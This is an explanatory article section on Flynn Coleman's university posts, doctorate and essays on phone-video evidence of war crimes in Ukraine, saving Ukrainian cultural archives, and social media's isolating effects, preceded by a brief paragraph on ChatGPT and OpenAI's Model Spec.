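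ChatGPT was writing passable essays soon after its release in November 2022, earlier than forecast. *Literature Is Not a Vibe* (RealClearBooks, 2025) recounts that The Guardian published a 1,200-word story about AI and grief, generated by ChatGPT, in March 2025. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it had reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. It reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI kept firm limits on its models and human oversight of them, and it still treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people want.

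## University posts, a doctorate and writing on digital evidence since 2020

After the talks about her book, Coleman moved into university research, taking up posts from about 2021 at Harvard, Yale, the European University Institute in Florence, Copenhagen, Milan and Columbia. Most were fellowships, research or teaching appointments that usually run for a fixed term, and some seem to have overlapped. Only Milan gives the years of her appointment. For the others, the best evidence is how editors and event organisers introduced her at the time.

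### Harvard, Yale and Europe

Coleman was a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, now called the Carr-Ryan Center. This seems to have been the first of Coleman's university posts in this period. The centre chooses a new group of fellows each academic year. NYSEAN's *Technology & Human Rights Fellowship*, a notice for applications due by January 2022, describes a one-year affiliation for research on what new technology, particularly AI, means for ethics and rights.

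She probably belonged to the group before that one. The Carr Center's *Looking Ahead*, published on 10 December 2021, contains comments from the centre's affiliates on human rights priorities for 2022, and Coleman's website lists a Carr Center piece on "human rights challenges for 2022". On 30 March 2022, the technology conference DES introduced her as a fellow at Harvard and a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, which studies law and new technology.

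It is less clear when these two fellowships ended. The online magazine Tech Policy Press still gave her both titles in May 2023, but it had printed the same biography, word for word, in April 2022, so perhaps nobody had updated it. The University of Milan calls the Harvard fellowship current in a profile headed "Fellow 2023/2025", so she may have renewed it. No source names her research project for either fellowship. Her articles on Ukraine, which carry her Harvard title, are the clearest sign of what she was working on.

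By the end of August 2022, Coleman was a Fernand Braudel Senior Fellow in the law department of the European University Institute in Florence, a postgraduate university founded by European governments (Zelizer, 2022, *Fire Side Chat with Flynn Coleman*). She was a fellow of the Information Society Law Center in Milan from 2023 to 2025, and her list of talks includes one there on AI and law. Her website also lists her as a visiting researcher in the law faculty at the University of Copenhagen, but it gives no dates, and the other universities' biographies do not mention the position.

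Coleman has also been a Fulbright Specialist, under a US State Department programme that sends American experts to institutions abroad for a few weeks at a time. Her biographies do not name her host institution.

### Columbia and the doctorate

Coleman is now a visiting scholar at Columbia University in New York, in the Women, Peace, and Leadership programme of the Climate School's Advanced Consortium on Cooperation, Conflict, and Complexity. She also teaches in the Negotiation and Conflict Resolution programme at Columbia's School of Professional Studies.

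The consortium's profile of Coleman at Columbia University gives her teaching title as visiting professor. Columbia's School of Professional Studies lists her as a lecturer, and that title is safer to use because the school employs her to teach. The school says her research and teaching cover war crimes, transitional justice, AI, climate, behavioural science and the future of democracy, but it names no course.

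Columbia University put Coleman on a panel about women and peace with Julia Vassileva, another visiting scholar, and Catherine Andela of the UN Department of Peace Operations. In Columbia's account of the discussion, a speaker describes a communal effort that was both justice and resistance and also taught financial and business skills. The speaker was probably Coleman, since the description closely matches the Chilean tapestry makers she met as a student. The same speaker asked, "Who still isn't at the table?" The question applies to formal peace talks, where women are often missing even when they have done much of the local work.

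Coleman has a Doctorate of International Affairs from Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). Neither she nor Columbia gives the year or title of her thesis, and its argument is unknown. Milan's profile lists her three earlier degrees but no doctorate, which suggests that she finished it in 2023 or later. Her newer biographies also describe her as a political scientist, which those from 2022 do not.

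### Phone videos as evidence

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within ten weeks, Coleman had published two essays about the war and spoken to Time about evidence of crimes committed in it. As a student, she had helped search satellite pictures for mass graves. In Ukraine, the people under attack were taking many of the pictures themselves, on their phones, as the crimes happened.

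The government encouraged them. Its Digital Ministry ran a chatbot called e-Enemy, which told users to make sure they were safe, film for up to a minute and attach the time and place. They had to log in through an official identity app, so the ministry knew who had sent each report. By April more than 253,000 people had used the chatbot to report on Russian forces. A separate website run by the Prosecutor General had received more than 10,000 submissions about possible war crimes.

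If a resident films soldiers firing on a car, the prosecutor has to show the court that the video comes from that street on that day and that nobody has changed it since. The original file helps because a phone usually saves the time, and often the location, as metadata in the file. A social media site may remove the metadata when the witness posts the video, and someone else can then repost it with a false caption. Real footage from an older war can also be passed off as new with a false caption.

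Investigators therefore keep the original file untouched and work on a copy. They also use a program to calculate a short code, called a hash, from the original's contents. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, so if the hash still matches years later, the file has not changed. A written log, the chain of custody, records who handed the file over and everyone who has held it since.

A hash cannot show that the video depicts a real event, because a video of a staged scene has a hash too. To check that, investigators compare the buildings and shadows with satellite images, look for other footage of the same event and, if they can, question the person who filmed it. International judges seldom exclude a doubtful video, but they can give it little weight.

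The amount of material slows all this down. Ulbricht, Moxley and colleagues (2022) write in *Digital Eyewitnesses* that lawyers must store hundreds of terabytes of footage safely, protect it from manipulation and authenticate it in court. In March 2022 the law and security journal Just Security reported that Ukraine's documenters relied heavily on volunteers working in a war zone, and that collecting too much was causing security and coordination problems.

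They also depended on social media companies, which can remove evidence when they enforce their rules against violent content. Two weeks into the war, YouTube said it had taken down more than 15,000 videos. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, asked companies such as Meta to change their rules for countries at war.

Investigators did have a common standard by then, the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, had published in 2020. It was the first set of global guidelines for collecting public digital material as evidence of human rights violations, and most of the Ukrainian groups that spoke to Time were using it. The basic methods have changed little since. American University advertised a talk in February 2026 on metadata, chain of custody and satellite images as ways to make wartime information usable in prosecutions.

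### What Coleman wanted from the evidence

Coleman told Time that war criminals are very hard to convict because the burden of proof is high. She thought technology often moved faster than the law, but saw signs that courts were becoming more willing to accept evidence from ordinary citizens.

She was more specific in *Bearing Witness in the Digital Age* (2022), an essay for Tech Policy Press. She wrote that photographs and videos would not be enough, because prosecutors also need proof of intent. This is the most useful legal point in her writing on Ukraine. She listed soldiers' insignia, phones and laptops, messages from their superiors and invasion maps as evidence. A video of bodies in a street shows that people died there. To convict a general who was far away, a prosecutor must connect the general to the killings, for example with an order or proof that the general knew of the crimes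 and did nothing to stop or punish them.

Coleman also wanted a record for people who might never see a trial. She told Time that survivors and families had a basic right to "not just justice, but a record, because memories fade". She had defended truth commissions in the same way. However, evidence that is good enough for a historical record may be challenged at trial. A historian can use an anonymous video if it fits everything else known about a massacre, but a defence lawyer will ask who filmed it.

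Ukraine's e-Enemy chatbot also sent its reports to the army, and the country's Security Service said they had led to successful attacks on Russian positions. She did not discuss the difficulties this creates. A civilian who reports a target may lose legal protection from attack while doing so, and defence lawyers can argue that footage from such a tool comes from one side's war effort.

Most of the essay is about censorship. It begins with the fall of the Berlin Wall and compares East Germany's control of news with Russia's blocking of Facebook and Instagram, which Coleman calls a digital Iron Curtain. She thought Vladimir Putin could never completely cut off a population used to YouTube and WhatsApp, and predicted that activists and hackers would end the censorship. So far the Russian government has tightened its controls, severely slowing YouTube in 2024 and restricting calls on WhatsApp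 and Telegram in 2025.

Coleman doesn't assume that technology will help establish the truth. She writes that anyone who shares a doctored picture helps spread disinformation, and that "we are all combatants". The phrase is odd for a war crimes lawyer, since an enemy may lawfully attack combatants. She also asks where the technology companies that acted against Russia were during the violence in Myanmar, Syria and Afghanistan.

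Coleman's website also lists "To Prosecute Putin for War Crimes, Safeguard the Digital Proof", with no publisher, date or author. The title fits her subject, but she may not have written the article, because the same list includes at least one profile of her by someone else.

### Saving a culture

Her second essay on the war, *The race to save Ukrainian culture, in the real world and online*, appeared in the Los Angeles Times on 1 May 2022. It starts in Lviv, where Lilia Onyshchenko, the city's head of historical preservation, was directing crews who wrapped monuments and covered stained glass with plywood. Putin justified the war by claiming that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. Museums and archives hold much of the evidence against that claim, so Coleman considers them essential to Ukraine's survival as a democracy.

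More than 1,300 volunteers were copying the archives from abroad through a campaign called Saving Ukrainian Cultural Heritage Online (SUCHO), which had backed up 2,500 digital collections from museums and libraries. It finished downloading the state archive of Kharkiv four hours before the archive's website went offline. SUCHO later included Coleman's article in its *Press Coverage*.

Coleman writes that deliberately destroying cultural heritage is a war crime, and cites the International Criminal Court's 2016 conviction of Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi for attacks on religious and historic buildings in Timbuktu. She doesn't mention that a museum can lose its legal protection if an army uses it for military purposes. A prosecutor would have to show that the attackers meant to hit the building and had no such military reason to do so.

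She also says that destroying a culture often comes before an attempt to destroy its people. The states that drafted the Genocide Convention in 1948 left out cultural destruction, so it does not count as genocide in itself, but it can help to prove intent. In a 2001 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the Yugoslav tribunal, where Coleman had worked, treated the destruction of mosques as evidence that the attackers meant to destroy the group. The saved archives show what existed before the attack, so they could matter in court as well as to historians.

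### A darker view of technology

A year later, Coleman (2023) wrote much more critically about the internet, arguing in *The Age of Atomization* that technology meant to connect people is isolating them. After earlier inventions such as the telephone, most people still met at work, at school and in public places. Now they can shop, study and date through a screen, and each person sees a different selection of news and videos.

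She blames the way companies make money. They sell advertising, so they need people to keep scrolling, and extreme posts hold attention better than careful ones. Users think they are choosing what they see. She expected the new generative AI tools to make things worse by producing convincing falsehoods cheaply.

Some of her evidence is weaker than she makes it sound. She says a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes a mental health crisis among teenage girls that is partly "directly attributable" to social media. The agency's survey, published in February 2023, found that 57 percent of teenage girls had felt persistently sad or hopeless, but a survey of that kind cannot show the cause.

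Coleman also writes that people should worry more about how a divided society will use its tools than about "alignment risk", the danger that an AI system will pursue aims its makers did not intend. She gives little argument for this ranking, and the dangers can add to each other. For example, a company competing for attention has less reason to check what its systems have learned to do. The remark is also surprising from someone who wrote a book about how to give machines good values.

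Her remedy is "digital third places", online versions of the places other than home and work where people meet, such as cafés and libraries. They would be non-commercial, and she names New Public, which encourages technologists to build healthier public spaces online, as a model. She does not say who would pay for the servers and moderators. Wikipedia, which is funded largely by donations, shows that a non-commercial site can become very large, but people use it more to look things up than to make friends.

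Coleman has kept some of her optimism of 2019. Her website lists older pieces called "We should embrace artificial intelligence—here's why" and "The transcendent promise of intelligent machines", and in 2023 she still wanted algorithms "embedded with humanity". Her explanation of bad technology had changed more. In the book she put much of the blame on the narrow group of people who designed it, and in the essay she blames the companies that own it. Hiring a more varied team would not solve that problem, because the team would still have to sell advertising. On this point the essay is closer to Randall Amster's review than to the book.

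Flynn Coleman's website lists two other titles, "The era of blurred boundaries" and "Words: technologies of power", just below this essay. If that part of the list runs from newest to oldest, she wrote both between May 2022 and May 2023. The list gives no publisher for either, and the titles alone do not show what she argued.

### Recent talks and the second book

Coleman has kept speaking about AI, increasingly in Europe. In June 2022 she closed an online careers event with a conversation about keeping humanity at the centre of work in difficult times. Her list of talks also includes a Berlin event in 2022, DES in Madrid in 2023, and undated talks in Bologna, Florence and nearby Fiesole. The Berlin and Bologna talks were both called "A Human Algorithm", so she was still presenting the book at least three years after it came out. No talk on the list is dated 2025 or 2026, though some of the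 undated ones could be from those years.

In 2020 Coleman said she was writing a second book. Her website and Columbia's biographies still list only one book by her, *A Human Algorithm*, so she has probably not published another. She also wrote the foreword to *Liderazgo, Emprendimiento y Género* ("Leadership, Entrepreneurship and Gender"), a Spanish-language book.
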